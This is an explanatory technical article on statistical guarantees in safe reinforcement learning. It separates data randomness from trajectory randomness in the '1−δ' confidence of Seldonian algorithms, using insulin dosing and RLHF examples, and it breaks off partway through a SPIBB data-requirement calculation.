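# Two layers of probability in high-confidence safe policy improvement

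## What is random when a policy is called safe with probability 1−δ?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards and costs that follow them. Most reinforcement learning algorithms give no assurance that the decision rule they produce will be better than the one already in use, which matters far more in a hospital than in a board game. One line of research offers a statistical assurance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm whose user chooses a performance floor and an error probability δ, and which returns a rule below the floor with probability at most δ. The new rule is usually called "safe with probability 1−δ", or 95% if δ = 0.05. This phrase leaves unclear what the 95% is a share of, and readers could easily mistake it for a share of the days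 on which the rule is used.

### One patient and one dosing rule

Insulin dosing shows all the parts. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, used it to test a method of this kind on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, who injects insulin before each meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high. Too much pushes it dangerously low, a condition called hypoglycemia that can bring on confusion, coma and even death. A small program, the bolus calculator, recommends the dose: it divides the gap between current and target blood sugar by one personal constant, divides the carbohydrates in the meal by another, and adds the results. Anyone who fixes the two constants has fixed a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Here a single dose gets all of the probability.)

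A *trajectory*, or episode, is one complete run of a policy, with its states, actions, rewards and costs. In the insulin study it is one day, with a blood-sugar reading for every minute. The *cost* C(H) of a trajectory H measures how bad that day was. The study took each reading below 108 milligrams per decilitre, squared the shortfall and averaged over the day, so deep lows count far more than shallow ones. The simulated patient eats three meals of random size at random times, so the same two constants give a different day each time. This variation between runs of one fixed policy is *trajectory randomness*. Thomas and colleagues plotted 300 simulated days under near-ideal constants and under constants that often cause hypoglycemia. Single days varied so much that you could not reliably tell from a few days' records which pair was better.

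The *expected cost* J(π) = E[C(H) | π] is the mean cost over all the days that policy π could produce, so it does not vary from day to day. These are days in the life of one patient, because the study aimed at a guarantee for the individual rather than for a population. The expectation can also be taken with other definitions of cost. For example, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adds up the costs within a run, giving later ones less weight, and then takes the expectation.

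The *baseline policy* is the one already in use, here the physician's initial choice of constants. The *training data* D are the records of days under the baseline. The physician has to choose a range and let the constants vary within it from day to day, because records from one unchanging pair would give no information about any other pair. A learning algorithm a takes D as input and outputs a policy, a(D). If the patient had eaten different meals in those months, D would have been different, and a(D) might have been too. *Data randomness* is this chance variation in the data set, and therefore in the policy the algorithm returns.

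### The formula, from the inside out

Write τ for the highest expected cost that the user will accept. The guarantee is then

> Pr over D ( E over H [ C(H) | a(D) ] ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

or, more briefly, Pr over D ( J(a(D)) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

C(H) is random because we can't know in advance which day H the policy will produce. Its expectation J averages over every day the policy might produce, so J is a fixed number, just as the average roll of a fair die is 3.5 however the next throw lands. Nobody knows J exactly, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that they can only estimate it in their experiments by averaging over finitely many runs. But J is still not random, so whether it exceeds the cost limit τ isn't random either. Tangri and Calliess accordingly define a policy as safe if J is at or below τ and unsafe otherwise.

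A fixed policy is either in the set of safe policies or outside it, so the probability that it is in the set can only be 0 or 1. Thomas and colleagues therefore reject a rule that a given policy must be in the set with probability at least 1−δ.

In the insulin study, τ is the baseline's own expected cost, so "safe" means no more low blood sugar, on average, than under the baseline. This τ is a fixed number, but nobody knows it exactly. The guarantee also assumes that the patient's metabolism and habits don't change. In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes between collecting the data and using the policy. They add that advertising firms often retrain their systems daily for this reason.

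In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues call it "a common point of confusion" which terms in the formula are random, and they name the training data D as the only source of randomness. Because D is random, the returned policy a(D) and its expected cost J(a(D)) are random too. They ask the reader to imagine drawing many complete training sets and running the algorithm on each one. At most roughly 100δ% of the resulting policies would be unsafe. If the algorithm itself makes random choices, those count as part of D. The probability 1−δ therefore describes the algorithm together with the process that generates its data, not any single policy it returns.

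A real patient has one history and gives one D, but data collection can be repeated with a simulated patient. The insulin study ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from a few days to a year. In each trial, the algorithm received freshly simulated records and returned a policy, and the researchers estimated that policy's average performance over 500 further simulated days. The 200 trials sample the outer probability, and the 500 days sample the inner expectation. When there was little data, an unconstrained algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent. The constrained algorithm did so in none of the trials, against a permitted 5%. This is good evidence about data randomness for this simulated patient, but individual days under a returned policy could still have gone badly.

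δ is allowed to be above zero because a finite set of records can always mislead. For example, a run of small, regular meals may make a dangerous setting look harmless. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, says that an algorithm required to be certain could not act at all. Instead, the algorithm can test the new policy on records it held back and return it only if the evidence is strong enough.

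### Keeping the two averages apart

A second version of the formula in the 2019 supplement, numbered S21, makes the separation explicit. It covers regression as well as sequential decisions:

> Pr ( E over D′ [ ĝ(a(D), D′) ] ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ĝ is an estimate, computed from data, of how far a solution exceeds the permitted limit, and D′ is another data set, independent of D but from the same distribution. Thomas and colleagues specify that the expectation is over D′ alone. Nobody has to collect D′. It has its own symbol so that readers can tell that the expectation does not average over D, the data that produced the policy. D stays fixed while D′ is averaged out, so the result depends only on D. If the expectation were over D as well, the bracket would contain a constant, and the outer probability would no longer apply to anything random.

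The same nesting appears in work on language models and robots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) treat the language model as the policy and one prompt with the model's response as a run, and they use a separately trained cost model to score how harmful the response is. They subtract τ from the expected score and put the difference inside a probability over D. Vignola and colleagues study robots that learn while operating. Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−2δ over the learning process and the algorithm's own sampling, every policy the algorithm selects meets the limit on expected cost. They write that this high-probability statement "plays a distinct role" from the expected-cost limit.

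### When the cost is simply harm or no harm

A physician may not care to grade days on a scale. She can look at a day's trace and mark whether it contains hypoglycemia, which is the procedure that UMass Amherst describes for the insulin case. In the formula this amounts to an *indicator cost*: C(H) = 1 if harm occurs during the run, and C(H) = 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then

> J(π) = 1 × Pr(harm | π) + 0 × Pr(no harm | π) = Pr(harm | π)

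and J has become a probability. The simplification has a price in data. When the insulin study replaced its graded cost with the fraction of the day spent at or below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the algorithm needed more records before it returned anything new, probably because far fewer readings then counted. A single yes-or-no mark per day is coarser still.

With an indicator cost, the guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In the supplement's example, a neural network classifies tumors as benign or malignant, and the user defines a network as acceptable if its probability of a false negative, a malignant tumor labelled benign, is at most 0.1%. (The supplement's next sentence has "false positives", evidently a slip.) If δ = 0.05, then with probability at least 95% over training sets, the algorithm avoids returning a network with a false-negative probability above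 0.1%. The 0.1% applies to the tumors that one trained network will classify, and the 5% applies to the training sets the algorithm might receive. For training sets on which the algorithm fails, the formula puts no limit on the false-negative probability, which could be 0.2% or 20%.

Even specialists' summaries can blur the two probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes users of such algorithms as specifying that "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". The 5% could be τ, so that at most one run in twenty goes wrong, or δ, so that at most one data set in twenty leads to an unsafe policy. UMass Amherst writes of limiting the probability that algorithms "produce undesirable behavior". An algorithm does this by returning an unsafe policy, but a patient would take the same words to mean a single bad outcome during treatment.

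### The resemblance to probably approximately correct learning

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning has the same structure, and Thomas and colleagues call their guarantees "similar in spirit" to it. A PAC algorithm receives labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1−δ over those examples, output a classifier whose error rate on fresh examples is at most ε. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) explains that "probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ and "approximately" to the residual risk ε. An error rate is the expectation of an indicator cost, where the harm is a wrong label, so a fresh example corresponds to H and ε to τ.

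The match is imperfect because a PAC learner must return a good classifier once it has enough examples, whereas an algorithm that meets the safety constraint may return no new policy, however much data it has. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet this constraint *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

Different papers use the phrase "two sources of randomness" for different pairs. Schnitzer and colleagues want to certify one fixed policy for new tasks. Their two sources are the choice of sample tasks and the variation between runs within each task. Both are part of the data, so the outer probability covers both. Their ε is the share of new tasks in which the policy's expected performance falls short.

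### Five data sets, five days

The table below uses invented numbers for the insulin case. The cost is an indicator, equal to 1 on a day with hypoglycemia and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is 10%, which is also the baseline's rate.

| Data set | Policy in use afterwards | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | J, the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | new policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% | safe |
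| D₂ | new policy B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | safe |
| D₃ | new policy C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | unsafe |
| D₄ | baseline (no new policy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% | safe |
| D₅ | new policy D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6% | safe |

Trajectory randomness changes the days within a row, and data randomness changes the data sets down the column. The verdict depends on J, the average over an endless row, not on the five days shown. Policy C is unsafe even though all five of its days went well. With a 20% chance of a bad day, that happens about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Policy B is safe but had a bad day. With an 8% chance of a bad day, at least one in five days is bad about as often (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34).

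The guarantee covers only the last column. If δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty verdicts in a very long table would be "unsafe". A real user sees only one row, with its J column blank.

Several other conclusions come easily to someone who hears "95% safe", and none of them is what the formula states:

- A method labelled 95% really does avoid unsafe policies on 95% of data sets, even when its statistics rest on approximations.
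- The patient will be fine on 95% of days. Vignola and colleagues say outright that a limit on expected cost is no guarantee about every realized run.
- Over data sets and days together, the chance of harm is at most τ. In the table it happens to be, since the J column averages 9.6%. Guarantees of this averaged kind do exist, and *Conformal Policy Control* contrasts them with the Seldonian kind, concluding that neither strictly dominates.
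- Of the new policies that the algorithm actually returns, at most 5% are unsafe. In the table it is one in four, although only one row in five is unsafe, because the row that kept the baseline counts as a success.
- The policy now running in this patient's pump has a 95% chance of being safe.
- After ten updates, each with 95% confidence, the confidence in the whole series is still 95%.

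## How do Seldonian algorithms produce a policy with a stated confidence?

The guarantee limits J(a(D)), the expected cost of the chosen policy, which nobody can observe. Seldonian algorithms therefore choose a policy using part of the data and estimate its expected cost from the rest, adding a margin for error whose width depends on δ. The logic is simple, and most of the effort goes into keeping the margin narrow enough for the algorithm to return a policy.

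### Split, choose, test

Thomas and colleagues set out the procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, and many later Seldonian algorithms follow it:

1. Split the data D into a training part and a test part. The 2015 paper puts one fifth of the trajectories in the first and four fifths in the second.
2. Search for a good policy using the training part only, and settle on a single *candidate*.
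3. From the test part, compute an upper bound U on the candidate's expected cost, with a method that gives too low a bound on at most a share δ of data sets.
4. If U ≤ τ, return the candidate. Otherwise return *No Solution Found* (NSF), which normally means that the baseline stays in use.

Steps 3 and 4 are the *safety test*. The algorithm makes an error only if an unsafe candidate passes, which means J > τ and U ≤ τ. Then U < J, so the bound has failed, which happens on at most a fraction δ of data sets. Returning NSF is never an error, because NSF counts as safe by definition.

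The split keeps the bound valid because the search fixes the candidate policy without using the test trajectories. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the search. It would be the same if a physician guessed the candidate, though a bad guess would make NSF more likely.

Because the form of the test is known in advance, the 2015 algorithm can use the training part to predict what bound each policy would get in the test. Among the policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted bound. With few trajectories, this search overfits and finds a policy that looks excellent on the training part but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore blend the candidate with the baseline when data are scarce, and use cross-validation to decide how far it may move from the baseline.

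*Conformal Policy Control* points out that although a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns, it can't regulate one that another algorithm has already trained.

### Why testing two candidates can double the error

Suppose the search proposes two unsafe candidates, and the algorithm tests both on the same data with δ = 0.05. Each one wrongly passes on up to 5% of possible data sets. If the two never pass on the same data set, at least one passes on up to 10% of data sets, so the error rate of the whole procedure can reach 2δ, as Thomas and colleagues warn. With 27 unsafe candidates and independent errors, at least one passes on up to 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75% of data sets.

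An algorithm can still test several candidates if it makes each test stricter. With ℓ candidates, it runs each test at error probability δ/ℓ, so the error probabilities add up to at most δ. For 27 candidates, this makes the margin in Hoeffding's bound, given below, about 45% wider, but the algorithm does not have to set aside data for a separate search. This method suits a user with a short list of ideas, whereas splitting the data allows a search through infinitely many policies. *SNPL* (2025) uses the entire data set for both learning and evaluation. It relies on *algorithmic stability*, which means roughly that small changes in the data have little effect on what the algorithm selects.

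### A bound from the candidate's own runs

The simplest case is one in which the test trajectories come from the candidate itself, for example in a simulator. Take 1,000 held-out trajectories with costs between 0 and 1, a mean cost of 0.03, and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues give as one option for their safety test, needs only independent costs and a known range from a to b:

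> U = mean + (b − a) × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here the square root is √(2.996 / 2000) ≈ 0.039, so U ≈ 0.069. The algorithm returns the candidate at the 10% threshold from the insulin table, but at a 5% threshold it would return NSF, even though the observed mean is only 3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many trajectories.

Hoeffding's inequality must hold for the worst distribution in the range, so its bound is often too conservative. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil also uses the variance in the sample. If the 1,000 costs are 30 ones and 970 zeros, this inequality gives U ≈ 0.053. Student's t-test gives about 0.039, but it assumes the sample mean is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. Its true error rate may exceed δ.

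### When the records come from another policy

We can't check whether a new dosing rule is safe by running it on a patient for 1,000 days, because it might harm the patient. Instead, the algorithm has to use records collected under the baseline to infer how the candidate would have performed, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced the version that adds a confidence bound, called *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*.

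Their tool is *importance sampling*. Each recorded trajectory gets a weight, which multiplies, over all its steps, the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's:

> w(H) = π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π_b(a_T|s_T)

The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the patient's body responds to each dose. The probabilities of these responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel in w(H), which can be computed without a model of the patient. Multiplying by w(H) replaces the baseline's probability of a trajectory with the candidate's, so the average of w(H) × C(H) over baseline trajectories is the candidate's expected cost J(π). The 2015 papers use the *return* R(H), the sum of rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and call w(H) × R(H) the *importance-weighted return*.

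The weighted values are correct on average, but a single value can be far off. Suppose the baseline gives a large dose at each of three daily meals with probability 0.1, and the candidate does so with probability 0.5. A day with three large doses has weight 5³ = 125. The baseline produces such a day once in a thousand days, and the candidate once in eight. If harm occurs on exactly these days, the candidate harms the patient on 12.5% of days. But 1,000 days of baseline records have a 37% chance of containing no such day, in which case the estimated rate of harm is zero.

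A bound has to allow for rare, heavily weighted trajectories that may be missing from the sample. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that the 1,000 trajectories come from the baseline, that weights can reach 10, and that the weighted costs again average 0.03. These costs can now range from 0 to 10, so Hoeffding's margin grows tenfold to 0.387 and U rises to about 0.42. The algorithm returns NSF at any threshold below that. Bringing U back down to 0.069 would take 100,000 trajectories. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a lower U, at most 0.16, but it still exceeds the 10% threshold.

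### Cutting off the tail

Thomas and colleagues found a way to remove the largest possible weight from the bound. Call the importance-weighted returns X₁ to Xₙ. They are never negative. Choose a threshold c and replace each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Truncation can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the mean of the Y's is also a lower bound on the mean of the X's. With one threshold for all trajectories, their inequality says that with probability at least 1−δ

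> expected return ≥ mean(Y) − s × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

where s is the standard deviation of the Y's in the sample. The first margin shrinks with the square root of n and the second with n itself. The range of the X's has disappeared, and only c remains. If c is too large, the last term grows. If c is too small, truncation removes too much of the mean. The algorithm picks c with one twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the other nineteen twentieths. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the condition, c has to be fixed independently of the evaluation sample, and negative rewards need shifting before the inequality applies.

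Truncation is suited to bounding returns from below. Truncating weighted costs would also lower their mean, which would make a dangerous policy look safer. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the user can instead define the return as 1 − C(H), bound the expected return from below, and subtract that bound from 1 to get an upper bound on the expected cost. Defining the return this way also helps when the candidate would take actions that the baseline never does. The data contain no outcomes for these actions, so importance sampling in effect gives them a return of zero, and Thomas and colleagues prove that the lower bound remains valid. An estimate made directly from weighted costs would instead give them a cost of zero.

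One experiment compared four inequalities on a short version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It used 100,000 trajectories from a mediocre policy to evaluate a somewhat better one. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion.

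| Inequality | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible value, divided by n − 1, and the variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | largest value in the sample | 0.055 |
| Truncated | the threshold c and the variance | 0.154 |

Returns can't be negative, so the first two bounds carry no information. The best threshold was around 100, far below the possible maximum.

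### How much data the 2015 methods needed

The same paper contains a marketing study that used a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. In each trajectory, the policy chooses up to 20 times between two classes of advertisement for one user, and the return is the number of clicks. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086, a difference of roughly one click per hundred users. After 2 million trajectories, the truncated inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. Thomas and colleagues conceded that such a small guaranteed gain may not justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803, while the bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

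Two million is a lot, but the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day. The problem is also unusually hard, because users click on only about 0.38% of the advertisements and most trajectories contain no click.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* then tested the complete procedure on Mountain Car, with δ = 0.05 and a floor set at the initial policy's estimated performance. Thomas and colleagues ran 100 trials for each amount of data. With 50 trajectories, the truncated inequality never led to a change of policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, and adding the cross-validated search reduced that number to 400. With 5,000, the procedure moved directly to an optimal policy. Versions that used a t-test or a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed fewer trajectories, but their guarantee is only approximate.

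The researchers also counted errors when the procedure ran repeatedly and gathered new data between runs. In Mountain Car, it wrongly classified a policy as safe less than 0.6% of the time, against a permitted 5%. It made no errors in a small gridworld or in a marketing simulation with another company's data. The marketing result is weak evidence because it comes from ten trials, and a method with a 5% error rate would make no errors in ten trials about 60% of the time. This version also reused old test data for later candidates, which the proof doesn't cover.

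### Insulin with a month of data

The 2019 insulin study needed far less data, largely because Thomas and colleagues treated each day's pair of constants as one random choice from the physician's range instead of weighting individual doses. This removed the product over time. The algorithm considered 27 candidates, each a smaller box covering a quarter of the range's area. Adopting a candidate meant drawing the constants from its box from then on. Days whose constants fell outside a candidate's box dropped out of its estimate, and the remaining days got equal weight, so the estimate was close to a plain average over about a quarter of the days.

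Because there were so few candidates, the study did not split the data and instead made each test stricter. The amount of low blood sugar under the baseline was also unknown, so the algorithm computed 28 bounds, one for the baseline and one for each candidate, each at an error probability of 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0018. A candidate passed if a pessimistic estimate of its low blood sugar was better than an optimistic estimate of the baseline's. The bounds came from a t-test, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. The researchers also used a rough model of the patient, but only to reduce the variance of the estimates, so it could do little harm. Constants chosen by trusting the model would have caused frequent hypoglycemia.

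The patient was simulated adult number 3 of the ten in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for animal trials. The Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data and always did after five. The safety test caused little delay, because the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about 75 days of data, which is about how much the unconstrained algorithm needed before 95% of its policies were safe.

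The study's 200 trials without an unsafe policy imply, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Without the patient model, the algorithm did return some unsafe policies, but in well under 5% of trials. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on all ten simulated adults and report that the algorithm reliably enforced its constraints for them too.

The study also shows that such an algorithm enforces only the constraint it is given. The new policies reduced low blood sugar but often increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 candidates and found that every one either broke the new constraint or lowered the overall return, so NSF was the correct result.

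### A safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the same design to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Their method, high-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), adds a second model to the cost model to score how helpful a response is. The search maximizes helpfulness under a pessimistic constraint that the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below τ. They then run a t-test on the candidate, using 4,000 held-out data points and δ = 0.1. Importance sampling is unnecessary because a language model can answer the held-out prompts without anybody acting on the answers.

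The researchers used HC-RLHF to train three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, and compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no safety test. HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses, as measured by the cost model. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to compare answers to 100 unseen prompts. For Llama, it rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties.

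HC-RLHF's guarantee was tested only on the smallest model. In 30 trials, each with 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. The trials show that the pessimistic search worked, but not how well the test catches a bad candidate.

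In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried five thresholds for Llama. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran the experiment only once and acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

### Learned cost and actual harm

The cost in the insulin study comes straight from blood-sugar readings. In HC-RLHF it is the output of another neural network, and the guarantee applies to the average of that output. If harm could be put on the same scale, then

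> average harm = average learned cost + average error of the cost model

The safety test bounds only the first term on the right. With 4,000 data points, the t-test's margin is about 2% of the standard deviation of the scores. The cost model's error could easily be larger, and more held-out prompts wouldn't reduce it, because the same cost model scores them all.

There is reason to expect such an error. Chittepu and colleagues note in an appendix that training against a learned reward can raise the reward while the responses get worse. The same could happen with a learned cost, because the search looks for responses that the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful ones that it scores incorrectly.

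Another problem is that the cost model's training objective does not fix where zero falls on its scale. The model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the more harmful one, and the objective uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the objective unchanged but could move the average from below τ = 0 to above it. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so it is hard to say what an average cost below zero means in terms of harm.

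*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also criticizes cost models trained on comparisons, and trains one directly on responses labelled harmful or harmless, which gives the scores a clearer meaning. Its cost model agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time, but the remaining 8% is more than many users would accept as a threshold for harm. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) address the related problem for rewards in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, presenting an algorithm that gives high-confidence performance guarantees without direct knowledge of the true reward.

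### What the test assumes

Importance sampling requires the probability with which the baseline chose each recorded action. A computer that picks advertisements can log these probabilities, but if a physician adjusts doses by judgment, someone would have to estimate them. Errors in these probabilities directly affect the result. If the recorded probability of a large dose is 0.1 but the true probability was 0.05, those doses get half the weight they should, and so does any harm they cause. The insulin study avoided this problem because a computer drew the constants from a known distribution.

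The guarantee also requires the environment to be *stationary*, or unchanging, and a language model's environment includes its prompts. Chittepu and colleagues name two ways this assumption can fail. Harmful requests that were rare in the training data may become common, and users may rephrase them to escape detection. Rephrasing is a response to the safety measures themselves, so it seems likely with any widely used model.

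Other agents are part of the environment too. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that has to work with unfamiliar teammates, for example in a warehouse. They assume that the teammates' behavior doesn't change and doesn't depend on the robot's policy. The teammates' action probabilities then cancel out of the importance weights, as the patient's metabolism does. But if other robots drive more boldly around a cautious robot, records collected with a reckless one no longer show how they would treat a cautious replacement.

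### Long conversations and recent work

Importance weights multiply over steps, so long trajectories can have very large weights. If a new chatbot is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recorded choices, the conversation has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies a team that has logs from a deployed dialogue policy and wants to certify a new one. It cites recent proofs that, when the old policy's choices depend on the history of the conversation, the number of logged conversations needed can grow exponentially with their length. Using a better inequality cannot remove this growth in general.

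But some of the waste is avoidable. Existing methods lose information by reducing each conversation to a single number before they compute a bound. *The Certification Exponent* treats certification as a series of bets, in which a bettor who keeps winning has evidence that the new policy is better. The bettor can also bet on the logged actions, at odds given by the old policy's probabilities. Under some conditions, this method needs close to the least possible data as δ approaches zero.

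In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) change what the test measures. They argue that expected cost is a single statistic that can miss rare catastrophes, so they constrain the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference policy.

One simple way to improve a language model's output is to generate N responses and keep the one with the best score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a safety test to choose N. The method computes lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1 that hold for all the candidate values of N at once, and it picks the value with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it stays with N = 1, the original model. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of unlimited data and only approximately for a real data set.

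## How does falling back on the baseline policy give a confidence guarantee?

A safety test gives one verdict on a whole policy. Suppose a patient's records contain many breakfasts and few late dinners, and a candidate policy changes the doses for both. Uncertainty about the dinners can make the candidate fail, and the patient then loses the improvement at breakfast too. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed a method that decides separately for each situation, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The method, SPIBB for short, changes the baseline where data are plentiful and copies it where they are scarce. ("Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, and has nothing to do with resampling the data.)

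### Count, copy, optimize

SPIBB assumes that the environment has a finite number of *states*, or situations, and that the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of what happens next. An action in a particular state, such as a large dose before a late dinner, is a *state-action pair*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data D.
2. Estimate a model of the environment from the observed frequencies. If a large dose at dinner led to low blood sugar on 3 of 12 occasions, the model gives that outcome a probability of 25%.
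3. For every pair seen fewer than N∧ times, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action. The user sets the threshold N∧.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. Since the value of an action depends on what the policy does later, repeat this step until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with one state and four actions:

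| Action | Estimated value | Seen often enough? | Baseline probability | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate comes from too few records, so its probability stays at 0.2. SPIBB gives action 3 all the probability it is free to move. The relaxed variant may also lower the probability of rarely seen actions, but may never raise it.

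### The loss that the theorem allows

Work on SPIBB measures a policy by its expected return ρ, the sum of rewards with each later step discounted by a factor γ. If cost is the negative of return, then J = −ρ. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

> ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ

This is a two-level guarantee with the threshold τ set at the baseline's expected cost plus ζ. For S states and A actions, the permitted loss is

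> ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2 × S × A × 2^S / δ ) ) − ( ρ̂(new policy) − ρ̂(baseline) )

where ρ̂ is the expected return in the estimated model.

The first term allows for errors in the model. The square root is an upper bound on the error for any well-sampled pair, and V_max, the largest possible size of the return, converts this error into lost return. Errors can accumulate from step to step, so the term includes a factor of 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps that matter (20 if γ = 0.95). The 4 arises because the proof allows for errors in both rewards and transitions, for both the new policy and the baseline.

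The second term is the improvement that the model predicts. It can reduce ζ but never increase it, because SPIBB may choose the baseline itself, so the policy it chooses is at least as good as the baseline according to the model. If the predicted improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a gain.

### One event behind δ

The probability δ enters the proof only once, as a bound on the chance that the estimated model is inaccurate. The model counts as accurate if, for all well-sampled pairs at once, its transition probabilities are within a total distance ε of the true ones, where ε is the square root in the formula, and its mean rewards are similarly close. For one pair seen N∧ times, the chance that the transition estimate is off by more than ε is at most about 2^S × exp(−N∧ε²/2). The factor 2^S accounts for every group of next states whose combined probability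 could be misestimated. Adding the bounds for transitions and rewards over all S × A pairs gives δ.

If the model is accurate, the rest of the argument involves no further probability. The baseline and every policy that SPIBB could return have estimated returns within 2εV_max/(1−γ) of their true returns. The estimated difference between two of these policies' returns is therefore off by at most twice this amount, which is the first term of ζ. Because the model's accuracy covers all permitted policies together, the search can compare any number of them on the full data set, without a held-out part or the stricter tests that the insulin study used for its 27 candidates.

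The model may be badly wrong about the rarely seen pairs, but SPIBB copies the baseline there. The proof treats each well-sampled action and the copied actions that may follow it as one compound action, whose outcomes are recorded in the baseline's data. The theorem therefore requires data collected by the baseline. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a uniformly random policy instead, SPIBB still outperformed its competitors, but it was not completely safe with N∧ of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

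Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian, although the inequality behind δ treats the data as random and the environment as fixed.

### Thirty-three million visits

Their first experiment shows how much data the theorem demands. An agent crosses a grid of 5 × 5 squares from one corner to the opposite one, where it receives a reward of 1. It has four actions, and each one moves it in the intended direction 75% of the time. With γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 0.1, and without counting on any predicted improvement, the formula gives

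> N∧ = 32V_max² / ( ζ²(1 − γ)² ) × ln( 2 × S × A × 2^S / δ ) = 1,280,000 × 25.6 ≈ 33 million

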